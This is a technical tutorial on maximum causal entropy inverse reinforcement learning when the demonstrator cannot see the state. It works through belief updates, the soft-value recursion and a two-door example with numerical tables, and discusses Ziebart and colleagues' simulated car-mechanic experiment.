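# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning under partial observability

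## Inferring rewards from someone who cannot see the state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from recorded behaviour. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a popular method for this. It models the agent as usually, but not always, taking the better action.

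Most expositions of the method assume that the agent sees the true state before each choice. However, a doctor who orders a blood test does not know which illness the patient has, and the test would be hard to explain if we inferred the doctor's aims as though they did. Such agents act on their observations so far, or on state probabilities estimated from those observations.

The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour is recorded and whose reward function is unknown. The learner is the algorithm or analyst that tries to infer that function.

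In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) quote Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, in which the learner must determine the reward function from measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, together with a model of the physical environment. Most algorithms of the following decade made the sensory inputs redundant by assuming that the agent could see the full state, which Choi and Kim consider often too strong an assumption in practice.

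### Rewards, features and too many answers

The fully observed version of the problem is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s'|s,a) of moving to the next state s'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent makes T decisions and cares about the total reward.

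A separate reward for every state and action is a lot to estimate from a few demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of known features,

r(s,a) = θ · f(s,a) = θ_1 f_1(s,a) + ... + θ_d f_d(s,a),

and only the weights θ remain to be found. The paper that introduced the maximum causal entropy method, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, has a nice example in a car mechanic. Every test and every repair has three features: what it costs the owner, what the mechanic earns from it and how long it takes. An ideal mechanic minimises the owner's cost, an overbooked one minimises time, and a less ethical one maximises profit. Inferring θ from the job sheets amounts to finding out which mechanic has the car.

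The feature expectations are the expected totals of the features over an episode. Since the reward is linear, the expected total reward is θ times the feature expectations. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. This means the learner can imitate successfully without identifying θ.

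Identifying θ is harder, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal, and every positive multiple of any reward in the set. Reward shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the episode. Along any trajectory, these additions sum to −Φ(starting state), which the agent cannot influence.

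Gleave and Toyer point out that rescaling and shaping do not change the best policy, while other differences between candidate rewards do, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. Those other differences are a concern if the inferred reward will be used somewhere new.

Real demonstrators also make mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues observe that usually no optimal policy exactly reproduces the demonstrators' feature expectations. Many randomised policies do, so we need a rule for choosing among them.

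### The answer when the state is visible

The maximum causal entropy rule picks the policy with the most random actions among all those that match the demonstrated feature expectations, to avoid assuming anything the data do not require. Causal entropy measures this randomness. For a fully observed process, it is the expected sum over time of −log π_t(a_t|s_t), where π_t(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s at decision t.

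"Causal" means that each action's probability depends only on what the agent knew when it acted. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition the actions on the entire sequence of states, including later ones, as though the agent could foresee how chance events would turn out. The entropy of whole trajectories is also unsuitable, because it counts the environment's randomness as well as the agent's and so, as Gleave and Toyer show, favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

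The policy that solves this problem has a compact form. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as three equations, given here for a fixed number of decisions T:

Q_t(s,a) = θ · f(s,a) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_(t+1)(s')

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s,a)

π_t(a|s) = exp( Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s) )

The computation starts at the last decision, with V_(T+1) = 0, and works backwards. Q_t(s,a) is the reward for the action plus the expected value of the next state. V_t(s), called the soft value, is the log of the summed exponentials of the Q values, whereas a standard planning algorithm would use their maximum. Subtracting the soft value from Q_t(s,a) in the last line makes the action probabilities add up to one.

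Suppose two actions have Q values of 1 and 0. The soft value is log(e + 1), about 1.31, and the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. With Q values of 5 and 0, it takes the better action over 99% of the time. So the larger the gap in Q values, the less likely the agent is to choose the worse action.

This also removes part of the ambiguity. Doubling all the weights now changes the predicted behaviour, because it makes the choices less random. If every state has the same available actions and episodes have a fixed length, a zero reward now implies uniformly random choice, so it no longer fits all behaviour. The ambiguity from shaping remains, because adding the Φ terms shifts Q and V by the same amount in each state, and the policy depends only on their difference.

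To find θ, the learner guesses some weights, computes the policy they imply (the forward problem), compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrated ones, adjusts the weights and repeats. The forward problem takes little computation in a small Markov decision process, but it causes most of the difficulty under partial observability.

### When the state is hidden

The mechanic cannot see the state of the car. When the engine fails to start, any of several parts may be the cause, and each test costs money and reveals the condition of one part. Dialogue systems have the same limitation, and Choi and Kim cite them as a practical motivation for the inverse problem. The system never observes what the caller wants, only the output of an error-prone speech recogniser. Its designers adjust by hand the balance between a successful call, a failed call and the penalty for asking another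 question.

The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought in techniques for POMDPs from operations research. A POMDP keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of a Markov decision process, and adds a set of observations, a probability O(o|s',a) of observing o when action a has led to state s', and a distribution over the starting state. The rewards still depend on the true state, which the agent cannot observe directly.

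It can remember, though. By its t-th decision it has the observation history

h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, ..., a_(t-1), o_t),

and in full generality a policy assigns action probabilities to every such history. Histories multiply fast. With three actions and two possible observations each round can go six ways, which makes about 60 million histories after ten rounds.

The belief b_t is a more manageable summary. It is the probability distribution over the current state given h_t, and Bayes' rule carries it forward one step at a time. After action a and observation o,

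b_(t+1)(s') = O(o|s',a) Σ_s P(s'|s,a) b_t(s) / P(o|b_t,a).

The sum in the numerator combines the old belief with the transition probabilities to give the probability of each new state before the observation arrives. The factor O(o|s',a) then gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely. The denominator sums the numerator over all s', which gives the overall probability of observing o. Dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

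The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so two histories that lead to the same belief give the same forecast of future states and observations under any plan of action. An agent that maximises expected reward can therefore ignore the history and choose actions based on the belief alone. This turns the POMDP into a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs, with the drawback that there is a continuum of them.

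### Whose view is limited

"Partial observability" can refer to the demonstrator, the learner or both, and each case needs a different solution. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the three cases.

Sometimes the demonstrator saw the full state, but the learner's record of the demonstration has gaps. For example, a robot may have to infer the rewards of patrolling robots to plan a route around them, even though they keep passing out of its sight. The patrols' decisions still fit a Markov decision process, but the learner is missing data. It can use methods for missing data, either ignoring the gaps or treating the missing steps as hidden variables and estimating them.

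When the demonstrator has a limited view of the state, a learner that has recorded every observation and action may still infer the wrong rewards if it models the demonstrator's choices as responses to the true state. The learner has to model those choices as decisions in a POMDP rather than a Markov decision process.

The expert and the learner may both have limited views. Suppose a camera films the mechanic's hands but not the reading on the meter. The mechanic cannot see the fault, and the learner cannot see what the mechanic learned about it. In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) use the term "information asymmetry" for cases where a learner with a partial view studies an expert who may know more. They note that even a learner that knew the true reward might behave differently from a fully informed expert, because it would have less information.

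Here the demonstrator has only a limited view of the state. In the easier case, the learner has the demonstrator's complete observation history and a correct model of the POMDP, and lacks only the reward. It can then run the Bayes update itself and attach a belief to each recorded action, as Djeumou and colleagues do with their demonstrations. The case where the learner lacks that history or model is harder and is discussed later.

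### The two-door problem

This section uses a small example throughout. A prize is behind the left or right door, with probability 0.5 each, and it does not move. The demonstrator has two decisions, and at each it can open the left door, open the right door or listen. Opening the correct door gives a reward of +2, opening the wrong one gives −4, and either ends the episode. Listening gives a reward of −0.5 and produces a sound from one of the doors, the correct one with probability 0.85. The three features are opening the correct door, opening the wrong door and listening, with reward weights θ = (2, −4, −0.5).

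The problem resembles the tiger problem, a standard exercise. In the version in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, a tiger is behind one door and a large reward is behind the other. As here, listening gives the correct answer with probability 0.85 and carries a small penalty. Unlike here, their game starts afresh each time, with the tiger and the reward placed at random.

Say that the demonstrator listens and hears the left door. The prize has not moved, so the transition step leaves the belief alone, and the update is

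b(left) = 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

In a longer version with three decisions it could listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left,

b(left) = 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.970.

If the second sound comes from the right, the two observations cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. The belief is the same whichever sound came first, so it omits that part of the history.

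In the two-decision version, opening a door at once has an expected reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Opening the indicated door after one sound has an expected reward of 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 4 = 1.1, or 0.6 after subtracting the 0.5 penalty for listening. Listening first is therefore the better plan, but a demonstrator who follows it will still open the wrong door 15% of the time. Osa and colleagues warn that demonstrations can be suboptimal when the expert sees only part of the state. These mistakes are suboptimal to someone who knows where the prize is, but they were good decisions given what the demonstrator had heard.

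Suppose an observer knows where the prize is and sees the demonstrator listen repeatedly before opening a door, at a reward of −0.5 each time. Listening would be a waste for anyone who could see the prize. If the observer forgets that the demonstrator cannot see it, they may conclude that the weight on listening is higher than −0.5, perhaps even positive, which would mean the demonstrator likes listening. An observer who takes the demonstrator's lack of information into account can keep the weight at −0.5 and explain the same listening by a belief of 0.5 about where the prize is.

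## Choosing actions from observation histories

To explain why a demonstrator listens before opening a door, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions based on what it has heard. The model assigns a probability P(a_t|h_t) to every action a_t after every observation history h_t. The maximum causal entropy rule determines these probabilities much as it did when the state was visible, with the history replacing the state.

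### The optimisation problem

In a recorded episode, the environment and the demonstrator take turns. The environment produces an observation, the demonstrator responds with an action, and so on. The probability of the whole episode is therefore a product of two factors,

P(O,A) = P(A||O) · P(O||A),

where O and A are the full sequences of observations and actions. The first factor, P(A||O), is the product of the terms P(a_t|h_t) and describes the demonstrator's policy. The second, P(O||A), is P(o_1) times the product of the terms P(o_(t+1)|h_t,a_t), and describes the observation process. The double bar stands for causal conditioning, which means that each term depends only on what has already happened.

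The learner has a model of the POMDP, so it knows the second factor and must estimate the first. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, describe the principle as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. Chen and Ziebart reverse the roles in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, where they assume a known control policy and estimate the system that responds to it.

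For a demonstrator with an unknown policy, the problem is to choose the probabilities P(a_t|h_t) that

maximise H(A||O) = E[ −Σ_t log P(a_t|h_t) ]

subject to E[ Σ_t f(s_t,a_t) ] = f̃, and Σ_a P(a|h_t) = 1 for every history h_t.

Here f̃ stands for the demonstrated feature expectations. If the demonstrator forgets nothing, the problem is convex in the products P(A||O), so every local optimum is global.

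The entropy has to condition on observations, not states. If a demonstrator always listens once and then opens the indicated door, its actions are certain given what it has heard, so H(A||O) is zero. Given the prize's true location, however, its second action looks random, with an entropy of 0.42 nats, because it opens one door 85% of the time and the other 15%. Djeumou and colleagues define causal entropy in a POMDP by conditioning on the states, so their definition can count noise in the demonstrator's hearing as randomness in its choices.

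### Summing out the hidden states

The features depend on the hidden state, but the policy cannot. To state the whole problem in terms of histories, the learner averages over the states that the demonstrator might be in. It needs two quantities for each history and action:

P(o|h_t,a) = Σ_s b_t(s) Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) O(o|s',a)

f(h_t,a) = Σ_s b_t(s) f(s,a)

The first is the probability of the next observation, which is the denominator of the Bayes update. The second is the expected feature vector of an action, given everything the demonstrator has seen. After one sound from the left door in the two-door problem, opening the left door has expected features (0.85, 0.15, 0), opening the right door has (0.15, 0.85, 0), and listening has (0, 0, 1).

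Neither quantity depends on the policy the learner is trying to find. The demonstrator chooses each action from h_t alone, so given h_t, the action provides no further information about the state. In Bayes' rule, the action probabilities appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel. The learner can therefore compute both quantities before estimating any reward weights.

The hidden states no longer appear in the problem. The demonstrator sees its own history, and each step adds an action and an observation to the end of it, so the problem is a Markov decision process whose states are histories. Ziebart and colleagues use this in their 2010 paper. They prove their main theorem for Markov states and features that add up over time, and they handle the partially observed case by summing out the hidden variables and running the same algorithms on full histories.

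### Deriving the policy

The solution comes from Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique that moves each constraint into the objective and attaches a price to violating it. Let θ be the prices for the feature constraints and μ(h) the price for the constraint that the probabilities at history h sum to one. The new objective is

Λ = H(A||O) + θ · ( E[ Σ_t f(h_t,a_t) ] − f̃ ) + Σ_h μ(h) ( Σ_a P(a|h) − 1 ).

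Gleave and Toyer go through the derivation for visible states, and it carries over once histories replace the states. Let ρ(h_t) be the probability that an episode reaches history h_t. Differentiating Λ with respect to a single probability P(a_t|h_t) and setting the result to zero gives

ρ(h_t) [ θ·f(h_t,a_t) − log P(a_t|h_t) − 1 + F(h_t,a_t) ] + μ(h_t) = 0,

where F(h_t,a_t) is the expected sum of θ·f − log P over all later decisions. In other words, F is the reward still to come plus the randomness still to come. Dividing by ρ(h_t) and rearranging,

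log P(a_t|h_t) = [ θ·f(h_t,a_t) + F(h_t,a_t) ] − [ 1 − μ(h_t)/ρ(h_t) ].

We write Q(h_t,a_t) for the first bracket and V(h_t) for the second. V(h_t) is the same for every action at h_t, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. It therefore equals the log of the sum of exp Q(h_t,a) over all actions a.

That leaves F. At the next history, the quantity inside the expectation is Q − log P, which equals V whichever action the demonstrator takes. So F is simply the expected V of the next history, and the solution is

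Q(h_t,a_t) = θ·f(h_t,a_t) + Σ_o P(o|h_t,a_t) V(h_t,a_t,o)

V(h_t) = log Σ_a exp Q(h_t,a)

P(a_t|h_t) = exp( Q(h_t,a_t) − V(h_t) )

The last decision has no future term. The Lagrange multipliers θ take the place that reward weights have in an ordinary planning calculation. Gleave and Toyer regard this resemblance as a partial justification for interpreting θ as a reward.

Histories multiply too fast for this recursion to be practical in long problems, which is one reason to work with beliefs instead.

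The two-door problem is small enough to solve by hand. The calculation uses the true weights of 2, −4 and −0.5, starting after one sound and working back to the first decision.

| History | Action | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one sound | Open the indicated door | 1.10 | 82.2% |
| After one sound | Open the other door | −3.10 | 1.2% |
| After one sound | Listen again | −0.50 | 16.6% |
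| No sound yet | Open the left door | −1.00 | 12.5% |
| No sound yet | Open the right door | −1.00 | 12.5% |
| No sound yet | Listen | 0.80 | 75.1% |

The soft value after one sound is log(e^1.1 + e^−3.1 + e^−0.5), about 1.30. Listening first is therefore worth −0.5 + 1.30 = 0.80. The model predicts that the demonstrator will usually listen and then usually follow the sound. It also assigns some probability to mistakes, such as listening a second time when no decision is left in which to use the answer.

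### Learning the weights

Substituting this policy back into Λ leaves a function of θ alone, called the dual:

g(θ) = V_θ − θ·f̃,

where V_θ is the soft value at the start of the episode, averaged over the first observation if there is one. The learner wants the θ that minimises g.

The derivative of a log-sum-exp is a weighted average, with the action probabilities as the weights. So the gradient of V at a history is the average over actions of the gradient of Q. The gradient of Q is f(h_t,a_t) plus the expected gradient of V at the next history. Following this through to the end of the episode adds up the expected features of every decision, which gives the modelled feature expectations. The direction that lowers g fastest is therefore

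f̃ − E_θ[ Σ_t f(h_t,a_t) ],

the demonstrated feature expectations minus the modelled ones. If the demonstrator incurs some feature more often than the model predicts, the learner raises that feature's weight.

Suppose the learner has 100 demonstrations of the two-door problem, in roughly the proportions that the true weights imply. In 25 of them the demonstrator opens a door at once. In the other 75 it listens, after which it opens the indicated door 62 times, opens the other door once and listens again 12 times. Averaging over the belief, the demonstrated rate for the correct door is

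(25 × 0.5 + 62 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.6535.

The learner starts with all weights at zero and runs the recursion backwards to get a policy. It then works forwards in time, multiplying action and observation probabilities to get the probability of each history, and sums the features weighted by these probabilities.

| | Correct door | Wrong door | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.6535 | 0.2265 | 0.8700 |
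| Modelled with zero weights | 0.4000 | 0.4000 | 0.8000 |
| Difference | +0.2535 | −0.1735 | +0.0700 |

Adding the differences to the old weights (a step size of 1) gives θ = (0.25, −0.17, 0.07) and completes one iteration.

With zero weights, the model listens first 60% of the time, compared with a third under a uniform choice among the three actions. Opening a door ends the episode, while listening leaves a further choice among three actions, and the entropy of that choice raises the probability of listening. Gleave and Toyer describe related distortions that arise when episodes end early, and recommend fixed-length environments for comparing algorithms.

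The first step also moves the listening weight in the wrong direction, from 0 to +0.07, although its true value is −0.5. While the prize has no value in the model, hearing a sound doesn't help earn reward, so only a positive listening weight can explain the extra listening. As the door weights grow in magnitude over later iterations, the sound becomes useful and the listening weight turns negative. The weights converge to about (2.06, −3.83, −0.46).

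These weights also maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two methods agree when the transitions in the data occur exactly as often as the model of the environment implies. This condition holds only approximately in a finite sample, but the agreement is exact in the two-door problem because the left and right sounds are mirror images. The likelihood method can also fit rewards that are not weighted sums of features, but the maximum entropy justification does not apply to those rewards.

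### Why the learner may average over the belief

The learner computed the demonstrated rate of 0.6535 from the demonstrator's belief at each decision, without using the actual location of the prize in any episode. It counted opening the indicated door as 0.85 of a correct door. This is legitimate because the demonstrator had no information beyond its history, and given that history, the prize is behind the indicated door 85% of the time. The belief average therefore has the same expected value as a count of actual prizes, without the random variation in where the prize was.

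If the learner counts the prizes actually found, luck can make the problem unsolvable. Suppose it counts 67 in the 100 demonstrations, slightly above the expected 65.35. A policy that matches the listening and the number of opened doors must open 25 doors immediately and 63 after a sound. Even if it follows the sound every time, it finds the prize only 12.5 + 63 × 0.85 = 66.05 times on average. So no policy can match 67 prizes, even though demonstrators who make exactly these choices will find 67 or more over a third of the time.

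Ziebart and colleagues' solution requires that some policy can achieve the demonstrated features and that the policy gives every action some probability. They note that the first condition follows naturally when the learner takes both the demonstrated and the modelled expectations under the same given observation process. The two-door data would break the second condition if nobody had ever opened the door opposite the sound. The Q values of the two doors differ by 0.7(θ_1 − θ_2), and the probability of opening that door would reach zero only if this gap were infinite, so the weights would grow for as long as the algorithm ran.

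The usual remedy is to match the features approximately. Chen and Ziebart require each expectation to lie within a margin ε of its target. In the dual, the margin becomes a penalty on large weights, which keeps them finite.

Averaging over the belief can hide a learner's mistake about what the demonstrator knew. Suppose the demonstrator can see the prize through a crack and always opens the correct door at once. Counting actual prizes would give a rate of 1, which no listener could achieve, so the mismatch would reveal that the learner's observation model was wrong. The belief average gives 0.5 for each door, so no such mismatch appears. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on the 2010 framework, addresses records like these, in which nearly identical observations lead to different expert actions because some context is missing.

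The average also needs the complete history. If a robot loses sight of the agent it is learning from, it has to fill the gaps with its current model of that agent. As *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) points out, the demonstrated feature expectations then depend on the model being learned, so they are no longer a fixed target. With complete histories, the beliefs do not depend on θ, so f̃ stays the same across iterations.

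### A guarantee about predictions

Many policies can match the demonstrator's features, and Ziebart and colleagues justify choosing the most random one with a guarantee about log-loss. The log-loss of a prediction is minus the natural log of the probability assigned to the action the demonstrator took. A forecaster who gave that action 80% has a log-loss of 0.22, and one who gave it 1% has a log-loss of 4.6.

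The maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case expected log-loss,

min over P of max over P̃ of E_P̃[ −log P(A||O) ],

where P is the prediction and P̃ is any policy with feature expectations f̃ in the given environment. (The 2010 paper prints the formula without the minus sign. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) restates it with the sign in place.)

The recursion gives a short proof. The log-loss of one action is V(h_t) − Q(h_t,a_t), which equals V(h_t) minus θ·f(h_t,a_t) minus the expected V of the next history. When these losses are summed over an episode, each expected V cancels on average with the V of the next history, so the expected total is V_θ − θ·f̃. This total is the same for every demonstrator with feature expectations f̃, whatever its policy.

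In the fitted two-door model, the expected log-loss is 1.12 nats per episode. Suppose a demonstrator always chooses the left door when it opens one without listening. Its feature expectations are unchanged, so the model's loss against it is still 1.12. A forecaster that gave the left door a higher probability would do better against this demonstrator but worse against one that always chose the right. No forecaster can get below 1.12 against a demonstrator that follows the maximum entropy policy, because no prediction has a lower expected log-loss than the true probabilities. Every other forecaster therefore has a higher worst-case loss.

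Chen and Ziebart prove the equivalent result for their reversed problem by treating it as a game between a forecaster and an adversary. The idea predates causal entropy. *Distributionally Robust Graphical Models* (2018) describes the same game for conditional random fields, a standard model for predicting a sequence of labels when all the inputs are available in advance. The 2010 theorem extended this idea to information that arrives one piece at a time.

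The guarantee assumes that the observation process is correct, that f̃ is exact, that the demonstrator used only its history, and that the two conditions on matching hold. Its usefulness also depends heavily on the choice of features. With no features, the guarantee would still hold, but the policy would be useless for predicting anyone's behavior. Chen and Ziebart warn that too many constraints cause overfitting when data are limited, and that constraints that are too loose give poor predictions.

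The worst-case log-loss guarantee also covers only prediction. The weights could be wrong in ways that would matter in a new environment, and this could not be detected from the log-loss in the current one. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) attributes the performance guarantee to matching the features and the log-loss guarantee to staying as uncertain as possible otherwise.

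### Why the conditioning must be causal

A model can overvalue risky actions if it makes each complete episode probable in proportion to the exponential of its total reward and then sums over whatever the demonstrator could not foresee. For example, suppose the demonstrator can take a sure reward of 1 or a lottery ticket that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The ticket has an expected reward of only 0.5, but the model makes it the more likely choice.

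The causal model averages the outcomes first and takes the exponential afterwards. The probability of choosing the lottery is

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^1) ≈ 0.38.

The alternative takes the exponential of each outcome and then averages:

(0.1 e^5 + 0.9 e^0) / (0.1 e^5 + 0.9 e^0 + e^1) ≈ 0.85.

Since e^5 is about 148, even a tenth of it outweighs everything else, so the second model predicts that a person who only sometimes makes mistakes will usually choose the worse option. If the model were fitted to the choices of someone who takes the lottery 38% of the time, it would estimate the prize's value to them as about 2 instead of the true 5.

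Ziebart and colleagues call the second model a latent CRF (conditional random field). They point out that it treats the agent as able to choose the outcome of a chance event, with a penalty equal to minus the log of the outcome's probability. Winning a lottery that has a 0.1 chance of success would carry a penalty of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, which is less than the reward of 5. Gleave and Toyer describe a similar case, in which a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise brings a reward of −100. The penalty for making the shortcut succeed is only log 2, about 0.69, so the shortcut can be more likely under the model than a safe route.

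Hidden states make this error more common, because any action whose reward depends on a hidden state has an uncertain outcome. In the two-door problem, opening a door at once has a value of −1 under the causal model. Under the latent CRF, its value is log(0.5 e^2 + 0.5 e^−4), about 1.31, as though the demonstrator could, at a small penalty, make the prize more likely to be behind the chosen door. Someone who could do that would have less reason to listen. With the true weights, the latent CRF predicts listening first only 40% of the time, compared with 75% under the causal model. A learner using the latent CRF would have to distort the weights to account for a careful demonstrator.

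Ziebart and colleagues also compare the two models in a pursuit game with three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent, and each agent likes or dislikes sharing a square with each of the others. After training on five simulated trajectories of 40 steps, the models predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal model consistently did better across six settings of the game. The agents could always see one another, so the experiment supports causal conditioning but does not test the treatment of hidden states.

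### The simulated mechanic

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the hidden-state case on a car mechanic diagnosing vehicle faults. They used a published Bayesian network for this task, a diagram of components with probabilities for how a failure in one affects the others. Each component either works or does not. The battery also has an age, and its chance of failure rises exponentially with age. The remaining links are deterministic: a component fails if any component it depends on has failed.

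The mechanic can test a component or repair it, and a repair may also restore other components that depend on it. Each action has the cost, profit and time features described earlier. The learner sees the tests, their results and the repairs, and has to predict the next action.

Ziebart and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a simulated mechanic. They drew faults from the network, given that the engine would not start, and let the mechanic work until the car was running. They fixed a set of feature weights and computed the optimal policy. At each step, they added Gaussian noise to the long-run value of every action and selected the action with the highest noisy value. This noise is similar but not identical to the randomness in the maximum causal entropy model, so the test allowed for a small mismatch between the demonstrator and the model.

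They compared their model with a Markov model that predicts each action from how often it occurred in the past, without accounting for the reasons behind it. The causal entropy model consistently had lower error and lower perplexity (a measure based on log-loss), even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate soon reached the limit set by the noise in the mechanic's choices. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't state the error rates in the text.

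One would expect the causal entropy model to have an advantage with little data. The Markov model needs examples of a situation to predict actions in it well. The causal entropy model has three weights to estimate, and can then predict how a mechanic with those weights would respond to a fault that never appeared in training.

But the learner also started with the exact network that generated the faults, which the Markov model did not use. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from modelling decisions as based on histories and how much came from having the correct fault network. A stronger baseline would have used the same network and features but assumed that the mechanic could see the fault. A comparison with the latent CRF, which Ziebart and colleagues used in the pursuit game, would also have been informative.

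The simulated mechanic also knew the true failure probabilities, remembered every test and updated its beliefs without error, as the learner assumed. A real mechanic might test the battery first because they overestimate how often batteries fail. The learner would attribute this habit to the costs, profits or times of the tests, and the experiment does not measure how inaccurate its weights would then be. Even for the simulated mechanic, the paper reports how well the model predicted actions but does not compare the inferred weights with the ones that produced the data.

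Ziebart's thesis uses recordings of real people, including over 100,000 miles of taxi driving and several weeks of indoor pedestrian movement, to test predictions of routes and walking paths. It doesn't use them to test whether the method can infer what someone wants from the checks they run to find a hidden fault.

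## Soft values computed over beliefs

The recursion over histories computes a soft value for each one, although many of these values are equal. In the two-door problem with three decisions, for example, hearing left then right leads to the same belief as hearing right then left. The model gives the same action probabilities in both cases, so the learner only needs to compute them once.

An agent that maximises expected reward can ignore everything in the history except the belief. The maximum causal entropy objective also rewards randomness in the policy, so the same result needs a separate proof.

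### Why the belief is enough

The recursion over histories uses the expected features of each action, the probabilities of the next observation, and the soft values of the next histories. The first two are averages over the belief, so they are the same for any two histories that lead to the same belief b with the same number of decisions left.

The last decision has no next history, so Q(h,a) equals θ·f(h,a), which depends on h only through the belief. The soft value and action probabilities follow from Q.

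Now suppose that the soft value at decision t+1 depends only on the belief at that point, and that two histories share a belief b at decision t. If the same action and observation follow both histories, Bayes' rule gives the same new belief, because it uses nothing from the past except b. The next soft values are therefore equal. Every term in Q is then the same for the two histories, so they have the same soft value and the same policy. Repeating this argument backwards from the last decision extends the result to the whole episode.

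The proof assumes that rewards add up over time and depend only on the current state and action. If the demonstrator earned a bonus for opening the door where the first sound came from, the sound sequences left-right and right-left would call for different choices even though they lead to the same belief. The learner could fix this by making the first sound part of the state. The proof also assumes a correct filter, meaning that the demonstrator's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives.

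How often the model listens also depends on the number of decisions left. At a belief of 0.5, it listens 75% of the time with two left but only 45% of the time with one left, when no later decision can use the observation.

Computing soft values over beliefs instead of histories can greatly reduce the computation. Ten sounds, each from one of two sides, can form 1,024 sequences, but the belief depends only on how many came from each side, so there are just 11 possible beliefs. In some other POMDPs, every history leads to a different belief, so using beliefs doesn't reduce the computation.

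### The same policy from hidden rewards

Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for a demonstrator that always takes the best action. Each action's reward includes a random term that the demonstrator sees and the learner does not. They show that the belief and the current observation together contain everything relevant in the history. The observation is needed because it can affect the reward directly in their model.

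If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values), the best action looks random to the learner, with probabilities proportional to exp Q. Economists call this the logit model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces its use in sequential decisions to Rust's 1987 extension of McFadden's work on single choices. In this reading, log-sum-exp is the expected value of the best option before the random terms are known.

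The same action probabilities can describe a demonstrator who makes mistakes or one who has reasons the learner cannot see, so the learner cannot tell the two apart from the recorded choices alone.

Chang and colleagues' soft value includes an extra 0.577 or so for each decision, because that is the mean of a standard Gumbel distribution. The extra amount doesn't affect the action probabilities if every action leads to the same number of further decisions. In the two-door problem, however, opening a door ends the episode while listening leads to another decision, so the constant would raise the probability of listening first from 75% to 84%. Shifting the distribution to a mean of zero removes the discrepancy.

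### The recursion over beliefs

Write f(b,a) for the expected features of action a under belief b, and b_(a,o) for the belief after action a and observation o. The recursion is

Q_t(b,a) = θ·f(b,a) + Σ_o P(o|b,a) V_(t+1)(b_(a,o))

V_t(b) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(b,a)

π_t(a|b) = exp( Q_t(b,a) − V_t(b) )

with no future term at the last decision or after an action that ends the episode. These are the equations for a visible state, with the belief in place of the state and a sum over observations in place of the sum over next states.

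Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2025), in *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs*, give the ordinary version of values over beliefs, which uses a maximum where the soft version uses log-sum-exp. With the maximum, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action at a given belief, whereas the soft policy gives every action some probability at every belief.

In the two-door problem, let p be the probability that the prize is behind the left door. At the last decision,

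Q(open left) = 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

Q(open right) = 2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − 6p

Q(listen) = −0.5.

The two doors are symmetric, so the table lists only beliefs of 0.5 and above. The last row is for the version with three decisions, where the demonstrator can hear two matching sounds.

| Probability of the likelier door | Q, open that door | Q, open the other | Q, listen | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
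| 0.5 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −0.500 | 0.294 |
| 0.85 | 1.100 | −3.100 | −0.500 | 1.296 |
| 0.970 | 1.819 | −3.819 | −0.500 | 1.916 |

With two decisions, either sound moves the demonstrator's belief from 0.5 to 0.85, so listening first has Q = −0.5 + 1.296 = 0.796. The demonstrator therefore listens first with probability 0.751 and opens each door with probability 0.125, the same probabilities as in the calculation over histories.

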